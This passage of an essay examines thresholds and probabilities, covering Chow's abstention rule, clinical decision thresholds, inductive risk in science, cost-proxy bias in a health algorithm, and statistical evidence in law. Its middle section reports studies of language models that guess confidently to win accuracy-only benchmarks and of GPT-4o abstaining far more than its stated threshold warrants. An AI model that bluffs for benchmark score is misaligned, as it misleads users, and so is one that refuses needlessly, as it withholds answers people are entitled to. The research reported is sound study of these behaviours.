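One objection is that a model built for one decision may be useless for another. Suppose the driver can also take a train that needs 20 minutes. The accurate model predicts 33 and 31 minutes for the roads, so the driver correctly takes the train. The inaccurate model predicts 10 minutes for road A, so the driver takes road A and loses 10 minutes.

A model that outputs only labels has the same problem when losses change. In the clinic of 1,000 patients, a model built for the threshold of 1/6 would label 200 patients for treatment, half of them with a 0.30 probability of disease and half with 0.80. If a drug shortage makes an unnecessary treatment three times as bad, the threshold rises to 3/8 and the clinic should treat only the patients with a 0.80 probability. The labels don't distinguish these patients from the other 100, so someone has to rework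 the rule, as Harrell warned in *Classification vs. Prediction*.

How much this matters depends on how stable the decision is. A delivery company that plans routes every morning with the same vans and costs can retrain its model on the rare occasions when something changes, but a company that sells one model to hundreds of clinics can't expect them all to have the same losses. Elmachtoub and Grigas also suggest training on a mixture of decision loss and ordinary prediction error as a compromise. This should keep the predictions closer to reality, though it may give up some of the benefit for the original decision.

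### One rule for every case

Institutions have another reason to fix the decision in advance. If one doctor uses a treatment threshold of 0.10 and a colleague uses 0.50, a patient with a predicted probability of 0.30 gets treatment only if she sees the first doctor. A hospital that builds one threshold into its software will treat patients with the same data in the same way, whoever is on duty. It can also publish the rule so that patients can check whether staff followed it.

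This is a good argument for having one threshold, but the hospital can have one without hiding the probability. It could show the probability, apply a common threshold by default, and change the threshold later without building a new model. A common threshold also ignores differences in how much individual patients fear the side effects.

Harrell concedes that the case for a bare label is strongest where there is almost never any doubt. His example is a program that reads printed characters. Each character has one right answer, repeated attempts give nearly the same result, and the user may have no time to think about close calls. If the program gives a probability of 0.999 that a character is an "A", the best label is "A" unless someone thinks that wrongly reading a character as "A" is more than 999 times as bad as missing an "A". Almost all users would make the same choice, so they lose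 very little when the developer makes it for them. Disease is different, because two patients with identical data can easily have different outcomes.

### Chow's rule for declining to decide

Even a program that reads characters meets smudged ones. The engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition, published an analysis in 1970 of when a program should decline to give a label. Suppose any error costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and abstention costs d. If the likeliest class has probability p, giving that label has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstention is cheaper when d < 1 − p, so the program should abstain when

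p < 1 − d.

Suppose a post office's program can pass a character to a clerk instead of reading it, and a misread character costs 50 times as much as the clerk's time. Then d is 0.02, and the program should abstain when its highest probability is below 0.98. If it gives a character a 0.95 probability of being "O" and 0.05 of being "Q", it should pass the character to the clerk. If a misread character cost only four times as much as the clerk's time, d would be 0.25, the threshold would be 0.75, and the program should answer "O".

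With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining can never help if d is 0.5 or more. This form of the rule also assumes that all errors are equally bad. When they aren't, the doctor has to compare the expected losses of all her options, as in the earlier biopsy example.

### Confidence targets for language models

A language model can't easily leave the decision to its user the way Harrell wants. If someone asks it for a person's birthday, it could give a probability for each of 365 dates, but people usually want a single date or a statement that the model doesn't have one. The model therefore needs some rule for when to answer.

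Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers have been encouraging models to follow a bad rule, which is to guess when uncertain. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Any answer that might be correct therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Of ten popular tests they examined, only one gave any credit for "I don't know".

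Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) An answer with a 0.80 probability of being correct then has an expected score of 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20, and one with a probability of 0.70 has 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t, on a different scale.

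*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another equivalent scale, on which a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstention earns 0. It cautions that this score gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can tell how likely its answer is to be correct.

Stating the target could also answer the objection about changing losses, because the user supplies the losses with each question and the model still makes the decision. Kalai and colleagues argue that a single model could then be the best at every target. They argue that if the penalty is unstated, a model that suits one user will be too cautious or too bold for another.

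*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions and shows how much the scoring matters. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each right answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1, it would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the instructions said there was no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and became the more accurate of the two, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

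### Whether models respond to the penalty

For this reply to work, a model has to answer less often when the stated penalty rises, and drop the answers most likely to be wrong. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether models do this.

Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. With one exception, the models declined more questions at each higher penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9 they still answered too many, and all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" every time.

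Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models barely changed how often they answered when the penalty for a wrong answer rose. They gave ten models questions from three tests, with penalties of up to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be correct, but the models kept answering nearly everything. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide made almost no difference. This study and the one by Kalai and colleagues used different models, questions and instructions, any of which could explain the disagreement. One plausible reason is that Kalai and colleagues stated the reward for abstaining as a percentage, which is also the confidence a model needs in order to answer. A model given only a penalty in points has to calculate that threshold itself.

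Wang and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were and applied the correct threshold to those numbers outside the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. On a scale where never answering scores 0, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17, but all ten models stayed below 0. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average, so the models were bad at both judging their answers and acting on those judgements.

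Other experiments found that models partly adjust to the penalty for wrong answers. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions under four scoring schemes, ranging from +1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one to +8 and −1. If a refusal scores 0, a model should be 89% sure before answering under the first scheme. Under the last, it needs to be only 11% sure, so even a blind guess among four options is worthwhile. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the models refused more as the penalty grew but were still some way from the best policy.

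*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was more likely to abstain when its confidence was low. Without a stated threshold, it abstained about half the time at a confidence near 77%. It abstained more when researchers stated a higher threshold, but Moon notes that it still abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. GPT-4o seems to have had a cautious policy of its own that instructions could only partly change.

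Moon's own experiment shows that a model can abstain more without following the threshold. He tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the number. Abstention had little room to rise above 91%, but it had plenty of room without the extra line, and the same increase in the threshold still lowered it by 5.5 points.

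Moon then tried a threshold outside the model. He asked each model whether its answer was correct, used the probability it gave to "yes", corrected that probability with known results, and released the answer only if the result was above t:

| Threshold | Questions answered with the "I abstain" line | Accuracy of those answers | Questions answered with the outside threshold | Accuracy of those answers |
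|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold gave clearly better scores at 0.50, where it allowed many more worthwhile answers. The difference at 0.75 was too small to be sure of, and at 0.90 both methods scored about the same as never answering. The outside threshold also depended on known results for similar questions. When Moon made the corrections on one set of trivia questions and applied them to a set that included more obscure subjects, the scores at 0.75 were worse than never answering.

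Training a model to follow stated thresholds has had mixed results. Moon trained one model on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which was not in the training examples, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 0.5. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same instruction again removed most of its tendency to decline. These were small models, and larger ones may learn the rule better.

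In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models with penalties as high as 100 and trained models of their own. Moon reports that a single model trained to adjust to different penalties responded only weakly to changes in the penalty. Models trained for one penalty each did better than an outside threshold when the penalty was high, but each new penalty requires training another model.

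## The view that values already enter the probability

The two views so far disagree about who should weigh the errors, but both treat the patient's probability of disease as a factual matter that doesn't depend on how bad an error would be. Some philosophers of science dispute this. They argue that to produce a number such as 0.30, somebody must first decide that certain data and methods are good enough to use, and that this decision depends partly on the harm a mistake would do.

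### Rudner's argument

People who thought that science involves values used to point out that scientists choose which problems to study and have human prejudices. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found this weak. An opponent can answer that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that good scientists try to keep their prejudices out of their work. His own argument is about scientific reasoning itself:

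1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

We would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner finds the same judgement about how much evidence is enough in ordinary statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and Rudner quotes a statement from a textbook of the time that there was "nothing sacred" about that figure. He also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists required that the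 first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they didn't require a higher one.

The fourth step depends on base rates as well as the harm of a mistake. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, point out that philosophers who discuss this argument have paid little attention to base rates. In the clinic where 15% of patients are ill and a missed case counts five times as much as an unnecessary treatment, a doctor should treat a patient whose test result is only 1.13 times as common among ill people as among healthy ones. If 1% of patients were ill and the losses were the same, the result would have to be about 20 times as common among the ill.

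A doctor can be 30% sure of something without first accepting a statement about her own confidence. Rudner's objection that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis therefore seems hasty as a claim about belief.

The view that values already enter the probability is more convincing about publication. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, the philosopher Katie Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner, but completes his objection by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. A researcher can privately waver between 0.25 and 0.35, but a hospital's software has to show something, so somebody has to decide that 0.30 is good enough to show.

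### What scientists accept before they have a probability

Heather Douglas's answer to Jeffrey works even if reporting a probability is not a kind of acceptance. In 1965 the philosopher Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the idea to earlier steps in research. Before scientists report any probability, they have to accept a method, data and background assumptions, any of which may be mistaken. Daniel Steel later made the point about probabilities in particular. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, quotes him as arguing that degrees of confirmation depend on accepting data, background knowledge and a probability model.

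Douglas's main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats the toxic pollutant dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours. American regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review used a newer classification system that was supposed to be clearer, but they still disagreed and had to vote.

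A pathologist who calls every borderline growth benign will probably miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer than it is. Calling them all malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous, and companies may then pay for unnecessary regulation. Douglas concludes that pathologists should consider both harms when they judge borderline slides. Hiding the doses from them would often remove the problem, but here the pathologists could recognise slides from the two higher doses by the visible liver damage, and most of the borderline growths were on those slides.

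Slides like these could also train a classifier. Suppose that of 100 similar slides, 20 show clear cancers, 20 are borderline and 60 are clearly benign. A model trained on the cautious labels will give a similar new slide a 0.40 probability of cancer, and one trained on the other labels will give it 0.20. A regulator who receives only the number can't tell which labels produced it. Douglas thinks Jeffrey's division of labour fails for this reason, since the people who are supposed to weigh the harms never hear about many of the risks. She adds that people act on what scientists tell them, so scientists are responsible for the foreseeable harm of being wrong, as anyone else would be.

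The pathologists could instead mark the 20 slides as borderline and let the regulator see both figures. Kaivanto and Steel attribute a general version of this reply to Gregor Betz, who thinks scientists can avoid deciding how much certainty is enough if they state their uncertainty fully. That works for one disputed category, but a model whose builders faced ten such choices, with two options each, would have 1,024 versions, more than any doctor could use.

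Douglas doesn't think values count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is, and she agrees with Hempel that, given a set of background assumptions, values don't affect whether the evidence supports a hypothesis.

### Karaca's bank and the patient at 0.30

Karaca applies the argument to classifiers with two classes. In his example, a bank's program multiplies figures such as an applicant's income and savings by weights, adds up the results and accepts the applicant if the total is above a cut-off. Training finds the weights and cut-off that give the smallest total loss on past applicants. Many different models are compatible with the same records, and the records don't show how much worse it is to lend to a bad customer than to reject a good one, so the builders have to decide that. A bank that values security over risk-taking will train a different model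 on the same records.

This example shows values entering a decision, which Jeffrey and Harrell would readily admit. The bank's program only accepts or rejects people and gives no probabilities. To see whether a builder's choices can also change a probability, take the clinic's patient at 0.30 and change one choice at a time (the figures are invented):

| What the builder changes | Her score | Would following up the clinic's patients reveal a problem? |
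|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | No, the score is right |
| Label: uses recorded diagnoses in place of biopsy results | 0.20 | Only if someone does biopsies |
| Sample: trains on equal numbers of ill and healthy people | 0.71 | Yes |
| Loss function: counts a missed case five times | 0.68 | Yes |
| Stopping point: trains for too long | 0.10 | Yes |
| Threshold: uses 1/6 in place of 0.5 | 0.30 | No, the score is still right |

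The choice of label affects the probability because, of 100 patients like her, 30 are ill but only 20 have a diagnosis on record. The choice of sample also affects it. Her test results are about 2.4 times as common among the ill as among the healthy, so her probability of illness is 0.30 in a sample where 15% of people are ill and 0.71 in one where half are. A model that is trained for too long starts to fit chance patterns in its records, and its probabilities often become too extreme. Karaca notes that it is difficult to choose when to stop training and that researchers have proposed various methods.

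Only the change to the loss function puts the harm of an error directly into the score. It counts the 30 ill patients as 150, so the score becomes 150 out of 220, or 0.68. Anyone who knows about the change can undo it by dividing the odds by five. A user who doesn't know might mistake 0.68 for a probability and apply her own threshold of 1/6, which would count the harm of a missed case twice. She would then treat everyone whose real risk was above about 4%.

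### Subjective choices and checks against outcomes

Philosophers had a similar dispute about climate models. Eric Winsberg argued in 2012 that when a modeller knows that two ways of solving a problem carry different balances of risk, her choice between them reflects a value judgement. Because climate models contain many approximations, he thought such judgements also affect the uncertainties that modellers attach to their predictions. According to Karaca, Margaret Morrison replied in 2014 that estimating uncertainty has subjective elements but still aims to find out what is true. Wendy Parker replied the same year that Winsberg exaggerated the influence of social values on the estimates.

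Morrison's reply works well against the claim that every judgement call is a moral one. A modeller can rely on experience to choose an approximation without thinking about who would suffer if it were wrong. Kaivanto and Steel also credit Parker, Morrison and Daniel Steel with the point that people may choose a threshold out of convenience or inertia, so the threshold's effects don't reveal their motives. The same goes for someone who trains a classifier on equal numbers of ill and healthy people because a tutorial did. But this is less of a problem for Douglas, who claims that scientists ought to consider the harms, whether or not they do.

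A more practical reply is that users can check a model's calibration regardless of what its builder valued. Following up the clinic's patients would show that the score of 0.68 is too high, whether the builder was worried about missed cases or careless. Karaca largely agrees, saying that comparing predictions with the true labels in new data involves no social values and that values are therefore less pervasive than Douglas suggests.

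Karaca also calls the choice of a suitable performance measure purely epistemic, which is harder to accept. One measure he recommends, the F1 score, equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula weights both kinds of error equally, although Karaca says that missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm.

Someone also has to decide how closely the outcomes must match the scores. Suppose 24 of 100 patients with a score of 0.30 are ill. If the true rate is 30%, 24 or fewer cases would occur about one time in nine, so the model may still be calibrated. A doctor with a threshold of 1/6 would treat these patients whether their risk was 0.24 or 0.30, so she needn't investigate further. A doctor with a threshold of 0.27 has a reason to collect more data before she trusts the score, because her decision depends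 on which rate is right. Rudner's argument applies to the hypothesis that the model is calibrated, though each doctor can use her own losses to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, as Jeffrey would want.

The check also can't show whether the builder chose the right outcome to predict. Models that predict different outcomes can each pass the check for their own outcome and still select different people for help.

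### Spending as a stand-in for need

This happened with a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the extra care and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score predicted a patient's medical costs in the coming year rather than a class probability, but a classifier's label can go wrong in the same way.

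The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients received less care because of barriers such as transport, competing demands from jobs, and distrust or bias in dealings with doctors. The program learned the difference in spending from the cost data, even though race was not an input.

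The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill at the margin. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the outcome, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

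| Outcome the model predicted | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models was best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict. A hospital can't choose a model from those results alone, because it first has to decide what the care programme is for.

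The manufacturer had ordinary reasons for predicting cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, insurance records contain reliable cost data, and a Society of Actuaries review of ten widely used programs judged them by how well they predicted cost. As Parker and Morrison would point out, the manufacturer may have chosen cost more for convenience than because of any view about whose illness mattered. The choice still had a large effect on who got help.

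Someone who agrees with Jeffrey could say that the program predicted cost correctly and that the mistake was to use its prediction as a measure of need. That defence is sound, but it means users have to choose the outcome being predicted, or at least find out what it was, before they apply their losses to the score.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758. Someone had to decide how much weight to give health and cost in that index. The count of chronic conditions also involves a judgement, since it gives high blood pressure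 the same weight as kidney failure.

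## The view that a high probability is not enough evidence for some acts

A hospital that predicts the right outcome, has accurate probabilities and has weighed its losses knows most of what it needs to decide whom to treat. Some philosophers and legal scholars think the same knowledge may not justify a court's decision. They argue that a judge should not convict people or hold them liable on statistical evidence alone, however high the probability. Such evidence rests only on frequencies in a group to which the person belongs.

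### The rodeo

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, described a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that he didn't pay is therefore 0.501. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false, so it seems the organisers should win a case against A. In Cohen's later version, the organisers pick someone at random from the seats and sue that person.

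The threshold formula also favours the organisers. If charging someone who paid is as bad as letting a gatecrasher off, the threshold is 0.5, just below the 0.501 probability that A did not pay. Ruling against all 1,000 spectators would produce 499 mistakes, while letting them all off would produce 501. But Cohen thought it plainly unjust for A to lose when there is a 0.499 probability that he paid. He added that the organisers could sue everyone else on the same grounds and collect 1,000 fees, although 499 people had already paid.

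A larger majority of gatecrashers doesn't remove the problem. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version in which only 10 of 1,000 spectators bought tickets, so the probability that any given spectator is a gatecrasher is 0.99. In another well-known example, 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nobody can tell which one took no part. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a probability of 0.9 (*Legal Probabilism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Each prisoner's probability of guilt is above that threshold, yet most scholars who discuss the case think it would be wrong to convict any of them on this evidence alone.

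Cohen blamed the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to one. Under this rule, the two sides in a lawsuit divide a fixed amount of merit, with 0.499 going to A and 0.501 to the organisers. Cohen preferred to compare how strong a case each side has made, on a scale where both can be weak. The rodeo organisers' case is weak because they have shown nothing about A except that he was there.

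### A witness who is no more reliable

Courts readily accept other kinds of fallible evidence. Enoch and colleagues imagine that a bus causes harm and a witness says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Such identifications by her are wrong about 30% of the time, but a court may still rely on her word. If there is no witness but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, courts will usually refuse to find against it, although the chance of a mistake is also 30%.

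The example resembles a real lawsuit. In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She couldn't identify the bus, but Rapid Transit Inc. ran the only bus line on that street. The state's highest court ruled against her because it wasn't enough that "mathematical chances somewhat favour" her claim.

The philosopher Martin Smith argues in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that a court would accept an unchallenged witness's testimony even if the claim were less probable given that testimony than given a 90% market share. If so, testimony must have some advantage other than a higher probability.

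### What the frequency lacks

Judith Thomson's 1986 explanation requires evidence to be causally connected "in an appropriate way" with the fact at issue (quoted in Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023, *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*). If a witness sees A climb the fence, his climbing causes her testimony. The count of spectators and payments is linked to A only in that he adds one to the total. But false testimony is a problem for this explanation. If the witness is lying and A really paid, no climb caused her testimony, yet a court with no reason to doubt her could reasonably find against him.

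Enoch and colleagues instead ask whether the court would probably have found differently if the claim had been false. If so, they call the finding sensitive. A finding based on an honest witness's testimony is sensitive, because the witness probably would not have said that A climbed the fence if he had paid. In the version with 10 ticket buyers, there would have been 11 if A had paid, and the probability against him would still have been 0.989. The court would still have found against him, so a finding based on the count isn't sensitive.

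Cohen's original numbers give an odd result under this test. If A is one of the 501 gatecrashers and had paid, 500 people would have paid and 500 would not. The probability would have been exactly 0.5 and the organisers would have lost, so the finding against A is sensitive. With 502 gatecrashers, one more payment would still have left 501, and the organisers would still have won. That finding is not sensitive, although the evidence for it is slightly stronger, so sensitivity can't be the whole explanation.

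Smith makes a related objection. His example is a riot in which people carry 100 televisions out of a shop, having paid for only one. The only evidence about Joe is that he is carrying one of the televisions. If he stole it on impulse, he would otherwise have gone home empty-handed, and there would have been no case against him. The evidence is then sensitive to his guilt, but Smith thinks a court still shouldn't convict him on it. If Joe is the one customer who paid, the same evidence isn't sensitive, so the court would have to know whether he was guilty before it could apply the test.

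Smith's own proposal is that every finding of guilt or liability should require what he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim this support if, given the evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If a witness swears that she saw A climb the fence but he had in fact paid, something must explain her false testimony, such as a grudge or a man who looked like him. Without such a witness, A's having paid would need no explanation, because 499 people did. A judge can check for normic support without first knowing whether A paid.

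Normic support doesn't ensure a high probability. So many things can distort a witness's memory that her testimony may be quite likely to be wrong, even though each mistake would have an explanation. Smith therefore sees a case for requiring a high probability as well. Enoch and colleagues have a more basic doubt, because they think nobody has a good account of what calls for an explanation.

Sarah Moss argues that a belief about a probability can itself be knowledge, and that a civil court should find against someone only if it knows that the claim is probable enough. This is hard to apply to the rodeo case, because the judge does seem to know that A has a 0.501 probability of being a gatecrasher. Moss answers that people who judge someone should keep in mind that he may be an exception to the statistics, and that the count doesn't rule that out. A critic could reply that a witness's testimony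 doesn't rule out a mistake either.

Lara Buchak explains this view in terms of blame. In her example, a phone disappears from a room that held only one man and one woman, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The owner should be about 91% confident that the man took it, but Buchak thinks it would be wrong to blame him. Blame requires a belief that he did it, and the statistics justify only a degree of confidence. In the same way, someone could bet that A didn't pay without being entitled to call him a cheat. This explanation works well for theft and assault, but it is less clear why it should protect a bus company, which may have to pay damages whether or not anyone blames it.

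### Accuracy and incentives

Even if statistics can't provide knowledge, a court may have good reason to use them. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose between two systems of criminal courts for their children to live under. Courts in the first convict only when they know that the accused is guilty, while courts in the second use evidence that falls short of knowledge but convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, and they call preferring the first a kind of fetishism.

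Their own reason for distrusting statistical evidence is practical and adapts Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of bad character. Suppose a man outside the stadium is deciding whether to buy a ticket or climb the fence. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and courts rely on that figure, he will lose in court whether he pays or not. If few people are gatecrashing, he will win either way. The law therefore gives him almost no reason to pay. Suppose instead that the court relies on a camera that catches 70% of people who climb the fence and wrongly flags 2% of those who pay. A $100 fine then adds an expected cost of $70 to climbing the fence and $2 to buying a ticket.

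This argument is close to the sensitivity test. The man wants to know in advance whether paying will keep him out of trouble, and the court can later ask whether it would have let him off if he had paid. But the practical argument depends on the setting, since someone who can keep a receipt still has a reason to pay, and a bus company's incentives are more complicated than a spectator's. Enoch and colleagues accept that where incentives give no reason to reject statistical evidence, the law should treat it like any other evidence of equal strength.

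### Explanations that keep to probability

Some writers agree that A should win but think probability can explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several such explanations. David Kaye argues that when a claimant offers only a statistic, the lack of other evidence is suspicious and the court should lower its estimate. Dale Nance thinks a claimant should lose if evidence that a court would expect to see is missing. These replies work well if the victim of a bus accident never looked for witnesses. But the rodeo example assumes that there is no other evidence to find, so nobody is at fault for its absence. Others object that A also belongs to groups with different rates of gatecrashing, which a later section discusses.

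Roush (2020), in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, frames the dispute as being about which probabilities a court should consider. One is the posterior probability, the probability of the claim given the evidence. The others are likelihoods, which measure how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The count of payments would be about equally likely whether or not A paid, so the ratio of the likelihoods is about 1 even though the posterior is 0.501. For the camera, the ratio is 70/2, or 35. A court that required a high ratio could reject the count and accept the camera. But Christian Dahlman argues that the ratio for such statistics can be well above 1 under plausible assumptions, and Marcello Di Bello argues that it is unknown.

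A bolder response is to give up the intuition. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, challenges the idea that such evidence is always insufficient. Eyewitnesses are often unreliable, and courts that used good statistics might make fewer mistakes. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan, who defend the use of probability in law, suggest that the puzzles arise only in hypothetical cases and that people may judge realistic ones differently. Betty Smith's lawsuit was a real case, but in another real case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California court let market shares determine liability because nobody could tell which company had made the drug that harmed the plaintiff.

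Dividing liability by probability would answer part of Cohen's complaint. If every spectator paid 50.1% of the admission fee, the organisers would recover exactly the 501 fees they were owed. The 499 people who had already paid would have to pay again, but only about half the fee each. Punishment can't be divided this way among the prisoners, because giving all 100 of them 99% of a sentence would mean knowingly punishing an innocent person.

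Hedden and Colyvan's suggestion is somewhat persuasive. Real courts can rarely be sure that no further evidence exists, and people may keep asking for more out of sensible habit, even in examples where it can't help. That would make their intuition less reliable in such examples, but it wouldn't show that courts should convict on a frequency.

### Loans, treatment and searches

People are fairly comfortable relying on statistics when the act doesn't accuse anyone. Enoch and colleagues give the example of avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad record, and they think some decisions about allocating resources may be similar. A doctor who treats the patient at a probability of 0.30 isn't blaming her for being ill. A lender who refuses someone with a 0.95 probability of default is judging a risk, and the applicant may have done nothing wrong. Buchak's explanation therefore gives no grounds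 for objecting to the refusal, even if losing the loan hurts the applicant more than a fine would.

The argument from incentives does apply to loans. An applicant can improve her chances by paying her bills if the lender's model uses payment history, but not if it uses only her age and the street where she grew up. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, develops a similar idea for law enforcement. She argues that the right to be treated as an individual allows statistical prediction, but only from variables that citizens can anticipate and avoid by their own choices. If police search students at a house party because most students at such parties drink under age, a sober student can escape the search only by staying at home. The search burdens him even though it doesn't convict him of anything, and he could not avoid it by obeying the law.

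In *State v. Loomis* (2016), an American court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after a program called COMPAS gave him a high probability of reoffending. Schmidt and colleagues argue that such forecasts are problematic even at sentencing, because they rest on statistics about other offenders. A defender of probability could answer that no witness can see a future crime, so a judge who predicts reoffending without a program also relies on what similar people have done. That answer supports using the better forecast if the court needs one, but it doesn't settle whether a forecast should lengthen anyone's sentence at all.

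### Three ways to get a calibrated 0.95

The same probability can rest on very different evidence. Three calibrated programs could each give a 0.95 probability that A didn't pay. The first is used at a rodeo where 950 of 1,000 spectators didn't pay, and it assigns 0.95 to every spectator. The other two are used at Cohen's rodeo, where one relies on A's age, address and past fines, and the other on footage of the fence.

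| | Crowd figure | Personal history | Footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the score above a threshold of 0.9? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likelihood ratio | About 1 | About 19 | About 19 |
| Would the score probably have been lower if A had paid? | No | No | Yes |
| Would a mistake need an explanation? | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Does using the score give A a reason to pay? | No | Not much on this occasion | Yes |

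A court that considered only the probability would treat the three scores alike. A court that also considered likelihoods would reject the first. Thomson, Enoch and colleagues, and Smith have reasons to reject the second too, since A's past was the same whether or not he paid on the day. Calibration can't help the court choose between these positions, because it measures only how often the scores are right, not what produced them.

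The footage is better evidence, even though it has a known error rate. Smith points out that a witness's testimony wouldn't become statistical evidence just because an expert attached a probability to it. He makes the same point about a Michigan case in which a court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo. Hertz owned 90% of such trucks, but the logo was also a sign of who owned this one.

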